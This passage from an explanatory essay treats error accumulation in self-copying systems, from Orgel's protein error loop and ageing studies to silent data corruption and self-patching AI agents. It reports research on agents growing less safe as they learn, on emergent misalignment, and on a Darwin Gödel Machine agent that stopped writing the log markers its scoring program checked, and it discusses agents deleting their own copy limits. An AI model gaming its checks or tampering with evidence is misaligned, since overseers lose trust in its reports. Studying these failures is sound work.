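|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| 5 | 0.19% | 0.41% | 0.61% |
| 10 | 0.20% | 0.65% | 1.6% |
| 20 | 0.20% | 0.88% | 5.7% |
| 40 | 0.20% | 0.99% | 44% |
| Long run | 0.2% | 1% | No limit |

With *a* = 1.1, the calculated error rate passes 100% in generation 49, so the formula must have stopped being realistic before then. In the first five generations, though, the two right-hand columns look much alike, so someone who watched a lineage for only that long would have trouble telling whether its error rate would settle.

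Better basic accuracy helps little if the feedback is too strong. With *a* = 1.1, errors reach 10% in generation 26. If the machinery made half as many errors to begin with, that would only be delayed to generation 32. Weakening the feedback until *a* is below 1 would stop the runaway.

Faulty parts that don't work at all help keep *a* low, because an inactive enzyme slows protein production but doesn't put wrong amino acids into new proteins. The danger comes from enzymes that keep working but make mistakes. Cells also break down many faulty proteins before they can do much harm. According to Harley, Orgel thought that such molecular safeguards were inadequate and that selection among cells was the more likely escape.

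Errors in proteins can also lead to errors in genes. *Phenotypic and Genetic Consequences of Protein Damage* points out that proteins copy and repair DNA, so damaged proteins may raise the mutation rate. Such mutations would remain even if the cell later replaced the damaged proteins. They could also occur in the genes for DNA repair. Cells that lose mismatch repair typically mutate a hundred or more times as fast as normal cells.

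An AI agent would have repair feedback if it edited the routine it uses to check its own edits. Suppose the routine runs a set of tests and a bad patch deletes one. Some later bad patches will then get through, and a few of them may damage the remaining tests. Here *a* would be the average number of further faults that each fault in the checking routine lets into that routine. A checking routine that crashes would be safer than one that approves everything.

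Restoring a flawless checking routine breaks the loop even when *a* is above 1. In the table's last column, an agent that did this after every ten generations would never exceed an error rate of 1.6%. But the reset must not depend on the faulty routine, which raises Rosen's problem again.

### Tests in ageing cells

The loop became famous as a theory of ageing, although Orgel hadn't proposed it as one. If the theory was right, old cells should make more faulty proteins than young ones, which biologists could test.

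Harley's review of the evidence up to 1979 lists results on both sides. Holliday and Tarrant found that human cells grown in the laboratory accumulated abnormally heat-sensitive enzymes towards the end of their lives, and insects fed altered amino acids died early. But viruses grew normally in old cells, which would have been unlikely if the cells' protein-making machinery had been failing. Gallant and Palmer also induced high error rates in *E. coli* without causing a runaway increase in errors.

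Harley then measured the errors more directly by starving human skin and lung cells of the amino acid histidine, which made them put another amino acid in its place more often. The substitution changes a protein's electric charge, so the faulty molecules show up as separate spots when an electric field draws the proteins through a gel. He used a computer model to estimate the error rate under normal conditions from the results in starved cells. *Protein synthetic errors do not increase during aging of cultured human fibroblasts* (Harley, Pollard and colleagues, 1980) reports a rate of about 1.1 errors per 10,000 histidines in both young and old cells.

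Harley's team obtained three cell lines already transformed by a tumour virus and found that they made two to five times as many errors as their normal counterparts. Virus-transformed cells generally divide for longer than normal cells, so a raised error rate evidently doesn't have to lead to collapse. In Orgel's revised equation, such cells could have a higher *r* or *a* and still settle at a steady level.

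Selection among cells may have hidden some errors in these tests. In *Clonal selection in cultured human fibroblasts*, Wojtyk and Goldstein (1982) followed twelve populations, each descended from a single cell. The error rate stayed constant in ten and jumped three- to fivefold in the other two. Populations with fewer errors tended to grow slightly better, so in a mixed culture they would come to outnumber the rest. The average error rate in an old culture could therefore be low even though some lines had got worse. However, the error rate didn't predict how many times a population could divide, which it should have done if errors caused the ageing.

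Results like these led most researchers to reject the theory. Warner writes in *Theories of Biological Aging* that it is "no longer regarded as a viable theory", though altered proteins do accumulate with age in mammals. According to *Accurate translation is important for longevity* (Ke, Seluanov and Gorbunova, 2018), researchers largely stopped considering errors in translation (protein synthesis) as a cause of ageing after the negative results of the 1980s.

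Interest has since revived, with better measurements. According to *Translational fidelity and longevity are genetically linked* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the older methods may have missed errors in rare proteins, and tests outside living cells may not have reflected what happens inside them. Comparisons between species have found that longer-lived ones make proteins more accurately. *Error-prone translation as a driver of proteostasis collapse and neurodegeneration*, a review from December 2025, describes experiments in which artificially raising the rate of translation errors produced many typical signs of ageing, such as protein clumps and shortened chromosome ends.

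Zheng and colleagues looked for the same connection within one species, using yeast strains bred from two parents. They found no significant correlation between translation accuracy and lifespan across all the strains, but one appeared when they left out the short-lived strains. They had predicted this, because if a strain dies early of something else, its lifespan doesn't reflect the effect of translation errors. Still, choosing strains by lifespan makes the correlation less convincing than one across the full set. More persuasive evidence came from replacing one parent's version of the gene *VPS70* with the other's, which cut translation errors by about 8% and lengthened life by about 9%.

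Even this experiment doesn't establish Orgel's loop. The effect of *VPS70* depends on the vacuole, where yeast breaks down waste. The method of counting errors can't distinguish accurate production from the removal of faulty proteins. Translation errors could also shorten life without causing more translation errors. To confirm a runaway, researchers would have to follow the error rate in the same line of cells and see it accelerate. The evidence so far suggests that *a* is normally below 1 in living cells.

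### Do self-copying space probes wear out?

Axel Kowald, who studies ageing, has applied Orgel's loop to machines. Von Neumann's scheme inspired proposals for space probes that fly to another star, mine an asteroid and build copies of themselves, which fly on to further stars. Even slow probes could cross the galaxy in a few million years, yet astronomers have found none in the solar system. Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, suggests that such probes break down after a limited number of generations. (Ceres is the largest object in the asteroid belt.)

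His argument starts from the fact that machines cut, weld and measure with limited accuracy. A probe with slightly inaccurate tools builds a copy with slightly worse ones. To illustrate the effect, he assumes that a probe in generation *n* works at a fraction *qⁿ* of full quality and needs

*T = k / (qⁿ − S)*

years to copy itself, where *S* is the quality below which it can't copy itself at all. With *q* = 0.95, *S* = 0.1 and *k* = 425, the first copy takes 500 years and the fortieth about 15,000. After 45 generations, quality has fallen below 10% and copying stops. If each generation travels five light years at a hundredth of the speed of light, the probes cover the first 100 light years in 29,000 years, need another 114,000 for the next 100, and never get beyond 225.

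Kowald assumes this decline instead of deriving it. As he acknowledges, any *q* below 1 eventually brings quality below the cut-off, so the model leaves out the case in which errors level off. It also leaves out Orgel's runaway, because the loss stays at 5% of the remaining quality however bad the probe's tools have become.

Kowald accepts that engineers could build a probe accurate enough to avoid the decline, as cells do, but argues that they would have no reason to. Strict quality control takes time and extra equipment, and builders with limited resources would want results within their own lifetimes, which he puts at a few thousand years at most. They would gain little from probes that reach distant stars long after that. He concludes that the best design is always one that eventually fails.

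This argument depends on motives, and it has to hold for every civilisation that ever builds such probes, because a single one that wanted its probes to last could fill the galaxy with them. Kowald also claims that the fastest design falls below the required accuracy, but supports this only with a sketched curve, not a calculation. We can conclude at most that self-copying probes might wear out.

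An error-correcting code can protect a probe's plans, but not its physical tools. The code adds extra symbols from which a computer can find and undo a limited number of errors. A simple example is storing everything three times and taking a majority vote, as in von Neumann's work on unreliable parts. As long as the errors stay within the code's limits, the hundredth probe can have exactly the same plans as the first. Kowald's probes still decline "without a single bit being changed" in their computers. A worn cutting tool, for example, has no extra symbols from which a computer could work out its original shape.

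A probe could still compare each part with the plans and reject the bad ones. But it would also have to build its measuring instruments, and errors in these could set off the same loop. In every generation, it could recalibrate them against a standard that isn't inherited, such as the wavelength of light from a given kind of atom, which is the same everywhere. Physical parts are harder to protect than data, but the machines that make them won't necessarily become less accurate.

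AI agents mostly avoid Kowald's problem because they don't build the computers they run on. A worn-out disk in the parent's machine doesn't make the copy's disk worse. The copy inherits data, which error-correcting codes can protect, but those codes would preserve a bad patch as reliably as they preserved the original.

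## Exact digital copying and its limits

Files are easy to copy accurately because a stored bit is either 0 or 1, and a computer that reads a weak signal writes the copy at full strength. Errors too small to turn a 0 into a 1 therefore disappear with each copy instead of adding up. The remaining errors are flipped bits and missing stretches of a file, and software can detect almost all of these with little computation.

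### Checking a copy

A *checksum* is a short number calculated from a file. The simplest kind adds up all the bytes and keeps the last few digits. If sender and recipient get different sums, something changed on the way. A sum detects most accidental changes, but it misses two bytes swapping places because the total stays the same.

A *cryptographic hash* is a longer checksum, often 256 bits, designed so that changing any one bit of the file changes about half the hash's bits. With a 256-bit hash, a randomly damaged file has about a 1 in 10⁷⁷ chance of matching the original's hash. If the hash function is good, nobody knows a practical way to construct a matching file deliberately, so the hash also reveals tampering, provided the tamperer can't replace the hash too.

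Unlike a hash, an error-correcting code shows where the damage is and how to undo it, within limits. Server memory typically adds 8 check bits to every 64 bits of data, which is enough to correct one flipped bit and detect two. Storage systems handle bigger losses. One might split a file into ten pieces, calculate ten more from them and put each on a different disk, so that any ten of the twenty are enough to rebuild the file.

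A model with a trillion 16-bit weights takes up 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, or two terabytes. If each bit has a 10⁻¹⁵ chance of flipping during copying, the average number of flipped bits per copy is 0.016, so about one copy in sixty has an error. Without checks, there is an 80% chance that at least one bit changes over a hundred generations. If each recipient compares its copy's hash with the original's and requests the file again when they differ, about one copy in sixty will need a second transfer, and practically no copying error will get through.

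The rate of 10⁻¹⁵ is an assumption, and errors in real storage can be more frequent. According to *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026), the physics laboratory CERN wrote about 97 petabytes of data over six months in 2007 and found 128 megabytes permanently corrupted. That averages 2.6 kilobytes for every two terabytes, but the damage needn't be spread evenly. If each incident had ruined a block of 64 kilobytes, about one two-terabyte copy in 24 would have been affected. The same source describes a 41-month study of 1.53 million disks that found over 400,000 checksum mismatches. The disk controllers had missed 30,000 of these, which were found only when the system reread its stored data to look for errors. A hash check would work just as well at these rates, but would require a few more transfers.

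A hash check detects only changes made after the hash was calculated. If a bit flips on the parent's disk and the parent then calculates a new hash, copies of the damaged file will pass the check. A lineage can avoid this by passing on the first agent's hash and checking every generation against it. But an agent that edits its files has to calculate a new hash after each edit, and that hash guarantees only that later copies contain the same edit, good or bad.

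### Errors made by faulty processors

A matching hash shows that a file hasn't changed since someone calculated the hash, but the contents may have been wrong already. If a processor makes a mistake while producing the contents, the hash will match the faulty version. Engineers call it *silent data corruption* when hardware gives a wrong result without any sign of an error.

In 2021, Google and Meta both reported on processors that give wrong results. Google's engineers described "mercurial cores", processor cores whose manufacturing defects cause errors only occasionally, for instance with particular numbers at a particular temperature. According to the blog post *When the Hardware Lies* (tianpan.co, 2026), these cores had corrupted encryption keys and caused a clean-up process to delete data still in use. Meta's *Mitigating the effects of silent data corruption at scale* (2021) describes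 a case in which such errors led to missing rows in a database.

*Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) estimates that about one in every thousand chips in Google's data centres can corrupt data silently. Meta (2025) also gives about one fault per thousand devices, compared with one per million for the bit flips that engineers used to worry about. On one of Google's server platforms, testing before deployment had caught only 12% of the defective machines that engineers found. When Google sent defective chips back to their makers, the makers couldn't reproduce any problem in 36% of cases.

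The median defective AI chip gave one wrong result per 1,100 hours of checked training. Combined with a defect rate of one chip in a thousand, this suggests one wrong result per 1.1 million chip hours, so an agent running on eight chips would get one about every sixteen years. This estimate is rough because it uses a median, and a few very bad chips could make the average much higher. The errors would also be spread very unevenly, since most agents would never run on a defective chip.

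Copies inherit such an error only if the agent saves the wrong result in its notes or retrains its weights on it. A copy on another machine then still has the wrong result, even though it no longer runs on the defective chip.

Such errors have received the most attention in training, because it uses many thousands of chips for months and stores the results of their calculations in the weights. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) notes that Google's Gemini team estimated in 2023 that silent corruption could affect training every one to two weeks. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a recurring training job at Meta that used about 32,000 GPUs, the processors that do most AI calculations. Numerical problems, including silent corruption, caused 37 interruptions, or 5.5% of the total. Engineers traced all 37 to seven machines,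 but an investigation could take days. In one case, 32 neighbouring weights out of two trillion had jumped by more than ten million.

### What a flipped bit does to a model

The effect of a flipped bit depends mostly on its position. A computer stores a weight in something like scientific notation, with some bits for the digits and others for the exponent, which sets the size of the number. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, flipping the last digit bit of a weight of 0.01 changes it by less than 1%, while flipping the top exponent bit multiplies it by 2¹²⁸, to about 3 × 10³⁶.

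In the earlier example, one unchecked copy in sixty had a flipped bit. One bit in sixteen is a top exponent bit, so about one copy in a thousand would have a weight that is wrong by this enormous factor. Such a copy would probably produce nonsense and fail to copy itself. Most of the other copies with a flipped bit would work almost exactly as before.

Experiments in which researchers deliberately flip bits are consistent with this. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026) ran 500 trials for each of several positions in 32-bit values and found that flips in the lowest bits were almost harmless, while those in the top two were the most damaging. Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, also found that particular exponent bits largely determine how bad the damage is. Models were more vulnerable while reading the prompt and producing the first token (a word or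 piece of one) than later on, and errors in the early layers tended to correct themselves.

*Rotated Robustness* (2026) reports a harsher test, in which about one in every 3,300 bits of a small model's weights was flipped at random. Most of the 500 trials left the model close to normal, but in 26 of them it became very bad at predicting text. The researchers also found individual bits that could cause such a failure when flipped alone. The test's error rate was about 300 billion times the 10⁻¹⁵ assumed above, so it is weak evidence about ordinary copying, but it shows that redundancy doesn't fully protect a model.

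Tests that flip one bit at a time may not represent defective chips well. Tung, Huang and colleagues simulated defects in a data-centre GPU for *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) and found that fewer than 40% of bit-flip events involved a single bit. Only about 1% of the corrupted results were infinite or not valid numbers, the easiest errors to catch. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) used real defective machines and found that wrong values were infrequent but sometimes off by large factors.

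Errors that do lasting damage can be hard to notice at first. Xia and colleagues injected errors into two small models during training, corrupting 100,000 values in 1% of the steps. Errors in the calculations that determine which earlier words the model attends to had little immediate effect, but they made the largest difference by the end of training. Errors elsewhere in the same pass caused bigger disturbances, which then faded. To catch the more damaging errors, the researchers do the vulnerable calculations twice and compare short fingerprints of the results, much as the recipient of a file compares hashes. Together with two checks that need less computation, this slowed training by 1.65% to 6.76%. Calculations can therefore have checks like those for files, but they take more computation and someone has to build them in.

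### Arguments built on exact copying

If copying can be this accurate, a population of self-copying machines might not evolve at all. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, argues this for microscopic robots that build copies of themselves. He was replying to a claim that evolution is bound to continue wherever competitors have limited resources and pass on their characteristics. His reply uses an equation by the geneticist George Price, which in its simplest form is

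*change in the average of a characteristic = covariance of the characteristic with relative fitness.*

Covariance measures how far two quantities vary together. Suppose half of a population of agents retry failed transfers and leave three copies each, while the other half don't and leave two. Dividing by the average of 2.5 gives relative fitnesses of 1.2 and 0.8. The covariance between retrying and relative fitness is 0.1, so the share of agents that retry rises by that amount, from 50% to 60%. If every agent retries, there is no variation, so the covariance is zero and selection can't change the share, however strong the competition.

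Yudkowsky discusses a proposal to keep the robots identical by encrypting their building instructions so that one flipped bit scrambles everything. A mutation would then produce a dead robot rather than a slightly different one. Errors in the robots' bodies could still spread, for example if a robot arm that is missing an atom builds arms that are missing the same atom. He calls such errors "prions", after misshapen proteins that make other proteins misshapen, and thinks they would rarely affect the rate of copying by much. The equivalent in AI agents would be a setting that a running parent passes directly to its copy, outside the files that the hash covers.

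He also points out that evolution needs frequent deaths. Once robots have used up the available material, hardly any new ones appear, so selection stops. Agents running on a fixed number of machines would have the same problem unless something kept removing them.

A reader replied that Yudkowsky's argument rules out complex new adaptations but not simple, dangerous changes. If robots copy themselves until a separate circuit stops them, one mutation that disables the circuit is enough to start unlimited growth. Encryption would block that mutation if it came from a flipped bit, but it wouldn't stop an agent from deleting its own copy limit, because a deliberate edit goes through the same steps as any legitimate update. The argument is therefore convincing for agents that never change their files, but much less so for agents that patch themselves.

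Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, similarly concludes that a language model that copies its own weight file replicates but can't evolve, because the copy is exact. In organisms, he adds, the drift barrier and the resources that accuracy requires keep selection from eliminating copying errors. But software can copy itself perfectly using almost no resources, so selection could reduce the mutation rate to zero, as it did in some of his experimental populations.

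Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman extend the argument to very long periods in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. They argue that AGI would make it possible to store a detailed specification of someone's values digitally, keep it intact with error correction, and distribute it so widely that no local disaster could destroy it. Institutions run by such AI could then stay the same for millions of years or more, unless a worldwide catastrophe or intelligent action interrupted them.

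Keeping more copies of a file can greatly reduce the chance of losing it. Suppose three sites each hold a copy, each has a 1% chance of losing it in any year, and the surviving sites replace lost copies at the end of the year. The chance that all three lose it in the same year is one in a million, so over a million years the file has a 63% chance of disappearing. With ten sites, that chance falls to about one in a hundred trillion. These figures assume that the sites fail independently. If a disaster destroyed every site once in 100,000 years on average, adding more sites wouldn't reduce that risk.

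Continuing to act on a file is harder than preserving it. An error-correcting code preserves the text of a rule, but the systems that interpret the rule may change as they learn, or meet situations where its meaning is unclear. A patch is also an intelligent action, so it falls under one of the exceptions that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman allow.

### Restoring an archived ancestor

Exact copying can also reverse a decline that has already happened. An archived agent still belongs to the least faulty class, but it doesn't run, change or compete. Restarting it undoes every click of Muller's ratchet since it was archived, even if all running agents share the same fault.

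In the earlier chain of a hundred agents, the last one had about 82% of the first one's fitness. If the lineage restarted from the first agent after every ten copies, average fitness would never fall below about 98% of the first agent's.

The archive has to be intact, which requires several copies and a hash stored where the running agents can't change it. It also has to include everything the ancestor needs to run, some of which, such as a valid password, may no longer exist.

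Someone then has to notice the decline, and small losses are hard to detect even with a good test. Suppose the first agent succeeds in 20% of its copying attempts. To detect a single fault that lowers this to 19.6%, a standard statistical comparison would need about 156,000 attempts by each version. Once fitness has fallen to 82% of its original level, about 1,800 attempts by each would be enough. A function that nobody tests, such as reporting to an operator, could decline indefinitely.

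AI companies already depend on restoration when they train models. They regularly save the training state in a *checkpoint* and return to the last one after a failure, which according to Salpekar and colleagues occurs every 18 minutes with 100,000 GPUs. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) showed on models of up to 1.3 billion parameters that repeating the latest training step can effectively repair the damage if a detector flags the error in time. Meta warns that the effects of slow corruption can take weeks or months to appear and that restarting may not help by then, presumably because the recent checkpoints already contain the damage, and a lineage of agents that keeps only its latest few versions has the same weakness.

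Finally, someone has to decide correctly whether to restore. Restoring doesn't help if a changed environment caused the decline. Even if faults caused it, the descendants may have gained more from good patches than they lost. For example, if patches have raised an agent's fitness by 30% and faults have lowered it by 10%, it is still 17% fitter than its ancestor. An agent that makes this decision itself relies on judgement that may also have declined, so the repair feedback Orgel described could return. An operator or a separate program could decide instead by comparing the two versions directly.

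### What exact copying costs

A lineage of exact copies keeps every fault the first agent had. If the first agent's backup routine never worked, it won't work in any copy, and selection can't help because no agent has a better routine.

Identical agents also tend to fail together. If each of a thousand agents has a 1% chance of failing on a given day, the chance that they all fail that day is negligible if the agents are different and fail independently, but 1% if they are identical and the cause is something they all encounter, such as an expired certificate. An attacker who finds a weakness in one identical agent has found it in all of them. Growers of the Gros Michel banana had this problem in the first half of the twentieth century, when a soil fungus spread through their plantations of cloned plants.

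The third cost grows with time. In 1976 the biologist John Maynard Smith introduced the term *lag load* for the fitness a population loses because its environment has changed faster than it could adapt. If *w* is the population's average fitness and *w*ₘₐₓ the fitness of the best possible type in the present environment, then

*lag load = (w*ₘₐₓ *− w) / w*ₘₐₓ.

A simple model shows how adaptation limits the load. Let *d* be the distance between the agents' traits and the traits the environment now requires, and let fitness, as a fraction of the maximum, be *e* to the power −*d*²/200. The required traits move 0.2 units per month. One lineage copies itself exactly, while another closes 5% of the gap each month.

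| Months | Lag load, exact copies | Lag load, adapting lineage |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8% | 3% |
| 50 | 39% | 7% |
| 100 | 86% | 8% |

The adapting lineage never catches up, but its gap levels off at four units, where each month's adaptation offsets that month's change in the environment. The gap of the exact copies keeps growing. The numbers are invented, and a real environment changes in jumps, but for any steady change, only the adapting lineage's gap levels off.

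Software environments do keep changing, for example when companies retire old interfaces, so a program that nobody updates eventually stops working.

Lag load depends on elapsed time rather than the number of generations. At the pace Air and colleagues recorded, a hundred generations take less than four days, and the environment would hardly change in that time. Exact copying would suit a lineage that spreads quickly and only has to last a few weeks. Over several years it would probably fail, and restoring an archived ancestor wouldn't help, because the archive would be out of date too.

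A lineage of agents could lock its weights, copying script and hash checks, and edit only the settings and code that deal with the outside world. Adapting could then introduce new faults in fewer places, but the locked parts would still go out of date.

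## How self-patching adds and removes faults

Hash checks catch practically every copying error but don't show whether a patch is good, so most inherited faults in digital agents probably come from patching rather than copying.

A rough comparison shows that language models introduce far more errors when they edit a document than computers do when they copy one. A document of 4,000 tokens contains about 128,000 bits. At the copying error rate assumed earlier, 10⁻¹⁵ per bit, a chain of a hundred copies has about a 1 in 80 million chance of introducing a wrong bit. In a test from April 2026, the best of 19 language models lost an average of about 3% of a document's content after two edits.

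### Documents edited over and over

That figure comes from *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026). To count editing errors without writing a correct answer for every edit, the researchers used pairs of instructions in which the second undoes the first. For example, a model splits an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense. In a new session, it merges the files back into one ledger in order of date. A perfect model would end up with the original ledger. The researchers ran ten of these round trips in a row on each document, for a total of 20 edits. They tested 52 kinds of document, including recipes, subtitles and crystal structures. Their scoring programs compared content, so 0.2 kg of butter counted as the same as 200 g.

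| Model | Content kept after 2 edits | Content kept after 20 edits | Runs with at least one large loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 4o | 45.6% | 14.7% | 96.4% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 71.5% | 55.2% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2% | 73.1% | 49.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 80.9% | 38.1% |

Large losses, meaning round trips that lowered the score by at least 10 points, account for about 80% of all the damage. A model typically returned the document almost intact several times and then ruined part of it in a single round trip, so results from short trials don't reliably predict results from long ones. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 both kept about 91% of the content after two edits, but after 20 edits GPT 5 had kept 48% and Kimi K2.5 64%. In runs extended to 100 edits, the decline slowed but didn't stop, and GPT 5.4 ended below 60%.

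Longer documents degraded more. After 20 edits, GPT 5.4 had kept 91% of documents with 1,000 tokens but only 60% of those with 10,000, which is a problem for an agent whose notes keep growing. The four models given tools for editing files and running code scored about 6 points lower on average than they did without them, although Laban and colleagues used only a basic harness.

Nothing in the experiment compared a new version with the old one before accepting it. An agent that keeps its earlier versions could probably catch many of the large losses, because a missing tenth of a file is much easier to notice than a wrong digit.

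The main exception was Python code, which 17 of the 19 models returned without loss. An agent's harness is often written in Python, so it may survive editing better than the agent's notes.

### Code that agents extend themselves

However, preserving a program is easier than adding to it. In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) had 15 models write programs and then extend them several times. At each stage, an agent received new requirements and its code from the previous stage, but no record of why it had written the code that way. It never saw the tests used for scoring.

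No model got through all the stages of any of the 36 problems. The best, GPT 5.5, passed every test at 14.8% of the 196 stages. Each stage repeats the tests from all earlier stages, so one early bug can make every later version fail. If only the tests for new requirements count, the score rises to 28.1%. Agents passed the tests of basic functions at 64.6% of stages at the start of a problem, but only 35.5% at the end. Some of this drop may come from harder requirements.

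The code also became harder to work with. Orlanski and colleagues measure "structural erosion", the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions with many branches. In one project, Claude Opus 4.7 kept adding cases to the program's main function, which grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages. Erosion increased in 77% of the agents' projects, compared with 53% of 473 projects that people had worked on.

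An eroded program may still work correctly, but erosion probably makes the next patch more likely to introduce a fault, because a change to a long, tangled function can affect many cases at once.

Per step, erosion grew five times as fast in the agents' code as in the human projects. This comparison is not entirely fair, because each agent step adds a whole feature to a young program, while a human step may change a few lines of a mature one.

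Telling the agents which kinds of bloated code to avoid gave them a better start but mostly didn't slow the decline. Across three GPT models, erosion was 34% to 58% lower with this instruction than without it. Erosion still rose from stage to stage in two of the models, while GPT 5.4's code improved from the first stage to the last. The share of stages in which every test passed fell by 2.4 percentage points on average.

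### Agents that become less safe as they learn

Patches can also damage functions unrelated to their purpose. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) measured how safety changed in agents that modify themselves through experience.

One coding agent, built on a large Qwen model, worked through a set of programming problems for three rounds and wrote down strategies that had helped. With these notes, its refusal rate for harmful code requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%.

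An agent's memories can suddenly make it behave badly. In a simulation of 100 rounds of customer service, an agent's behavior was stable for the first 50. Then it granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds lead to high ratings. By round 60 its safety score had collapsed. In a separate test, the researchers gave seven leading models invented memories of this kind, and most of the models acted against the interests of the customer or the company in more than 60% of cases. Without the memories, none did. The fault would therefore be easy to undo by deleting the memories, if someone noticed it.

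Another agent improved its own working procedure for programming tasks and ended up generating three answers and combining them. The combining step favored the most detailed answer, which for a harmful request was often the most harmful one. The agent's refusal rate dropped from 36.3% to 5.6%.

Agents also inherit the tools they write or adopt. Shao and colleagues gave eight models a harmless task, for which they could write a tool, and then a similar task with a security risk. For instance, an agent might write a tool that unpacks archives and later use it on an archive designed to reach files outside its folder. On average, the models handled the risky task unsafely in 65.5% of cases. When agents considered software from the internet that contained hidden malicious code, the most cautious model rejected only 7.3% of it. An explicit instruction to check for safety raised this to 69%.

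All these agents kept what seemed to help with their tasks, but nothing in the process measured whether they still refused harmful requests. Reminding the coding agent to treat memories as references rather than rules raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below its original rate.

### Agents that rewrite their own program

In the experiments so far, agents mostly got worse. The best-known case of an agent that got better by editing itself is the Darwin Gödel Machine. It is named after a theoretical design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, in which a program may rewrite itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. Nobody can prove this for a realistic agent, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a test. The system starts from one coding agent and repeats three steps.

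1. It picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. High scores and few offspring improve an agent's chances, but any agent without a perfect score can become a parent.
2. A separate language model reads the logs of the parent's failed tasks and proposes an improvement. The parent then edits its own code accordingly.
3. The new agent takes a coding test. It joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent. Otherwise the system discards it.

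The weights of the underlying model stay fixed, so only the harness changes. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks it attempted from SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs, compared with 20% for the original agent. The researchers also ran the system without some of its parts and on Polyglot, a second set of tasks in several programming languages.

| Version of the system | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
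|---|---|---|
| Complete | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always edits the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Original agent does all the editing | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always edits the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The last version resembles the chain of a hundred self-editing agents described at the beginning. Its SWE-bench score hardly improved, and its Polyglot score stayed at the original agent's 14%. A poor edit carried over to later agents and made further improvements harder.

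Even in the complete system, only 51.3% of new agents kept the basic ability to edit code. If every self-edit had this chance of success and nobody screened the results, about one in 800 chains of ten edits would preserve that ability. The complete system improved because it could discard the failures and return to any earlier agent, which it did routinely as part of its search. Two of the edits that led to the best agent had lowered the score, so a rule that accepted only immediate improvements would have blocked that route.

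These results come from models that are now old, and the main SWE-bench result comes from a single run. The gains still seem real, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 59.5% of tasks in the best agent's harness, compared with 19% in the original.

The system also produced a clear case of an agent gaming its test. The underlying model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as plain text without using the tool. For instance, it might report that all tests had passed when it hadn't run any. In a separate experiment, Zhang, Hu and colleagues asked the system to fix this. The harness wrote markers into its log whenever the agent used a tool, so their scoring program counted any markers in the model's own text as evidence of a made-up tool call.

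One agent got a perfect score after only two modifications because it had stopped writing the markers, although it was instructed to leave them alone. The problem remained, but the scoring program could no longer detect it. Another agent partly solved the problem without this trick and scored lower.

The agents gamed the scoring program more often when they could see it while editing themselves. Hiding it didn't fully prevent gaming, however, because the program relied on a log that the agents' own code produced. An agent can tamper with a check if it can change either the check or the evidence the check uses.

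In the main experiment, the agents couldn't change the archive or the rule for choosing parents. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), two other systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, can edit the procedure by which they modify themselves, and have improved in several domains. Editing that procedure could speed up progress, but it also lets a bad patch damage more of the repair machinery.

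Some successors of the Darwin Gödel Machine instead change how the system evaluates a patch. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which evaluates an agent by its whole clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants. This makes sense because an agent can score well and still be a poor starting point for further edits. According to Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, who proposed the introspection threshold, the Red Queen Gödel Machine lets the evaluator evolve along with the agents, but only within limited periods. This keeps the target steadier than if both changed freely.

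### Changes to the weights

Weights need separate treatment because an agent can't inspect a change to them the way it can inspect a patch to its harness. It also can't reverse only the harmful part of a weight update, so it has to restore the earlier weights or train again.

Shao and colleagues followed two small models as they trained themselves with Absolute-Zero, a method in which a model invents programming problems and learns by solving them. Every ten steps, they tested how often each model responded safely to harmful requests. Both became gradually less safe over 200 steps, without the sudden collapse of the customer service agent. They found that safety can decline this way even if the training data contains nothing explicitly harmful. For one model, a short course of safety training afterwards raised the share of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level.

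Narrow training can have broad effects. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of the questions in a small set unrelated to code. They called this *emergent misalignment*. It didn't appear when the users in the examples had asked for insecure code for a computer security class, so the apparent intention behind the code seems to matter as well as the code itself.

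Shao and colleagues point out that Betley's team chose bad examples deliberately, whereas their own agents became less safe through ordinary self-training. An agent that retrains itself on its work logs might learn from bad examples or become less safe through ordinary self-training. If the logs contain a habit of cutting corners, for instance, training on them could also change other behavior, and a test of the skill the agent meant to improve wouldn't detect that change.

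A different problem arises when models learn from the output of earlier models. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a language model on Wikipedia text, trained a second model on text the first had written, and repeated this over several generations. The models got worse, and rare kinds of content disappeared first. This *model collapse* resembles drift, because any finite sample of text leaves out some rare things by chance, and the next model can't learn them.

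A simple model shows why collapse depends on what happens to the original data. Suppose each generation estimates a single number by averaging 100 measurements. The first generation uses real measurements, and its estimate has a typical squared error of *v*. It then produces 100 artificial measurements scattered around that estimate.

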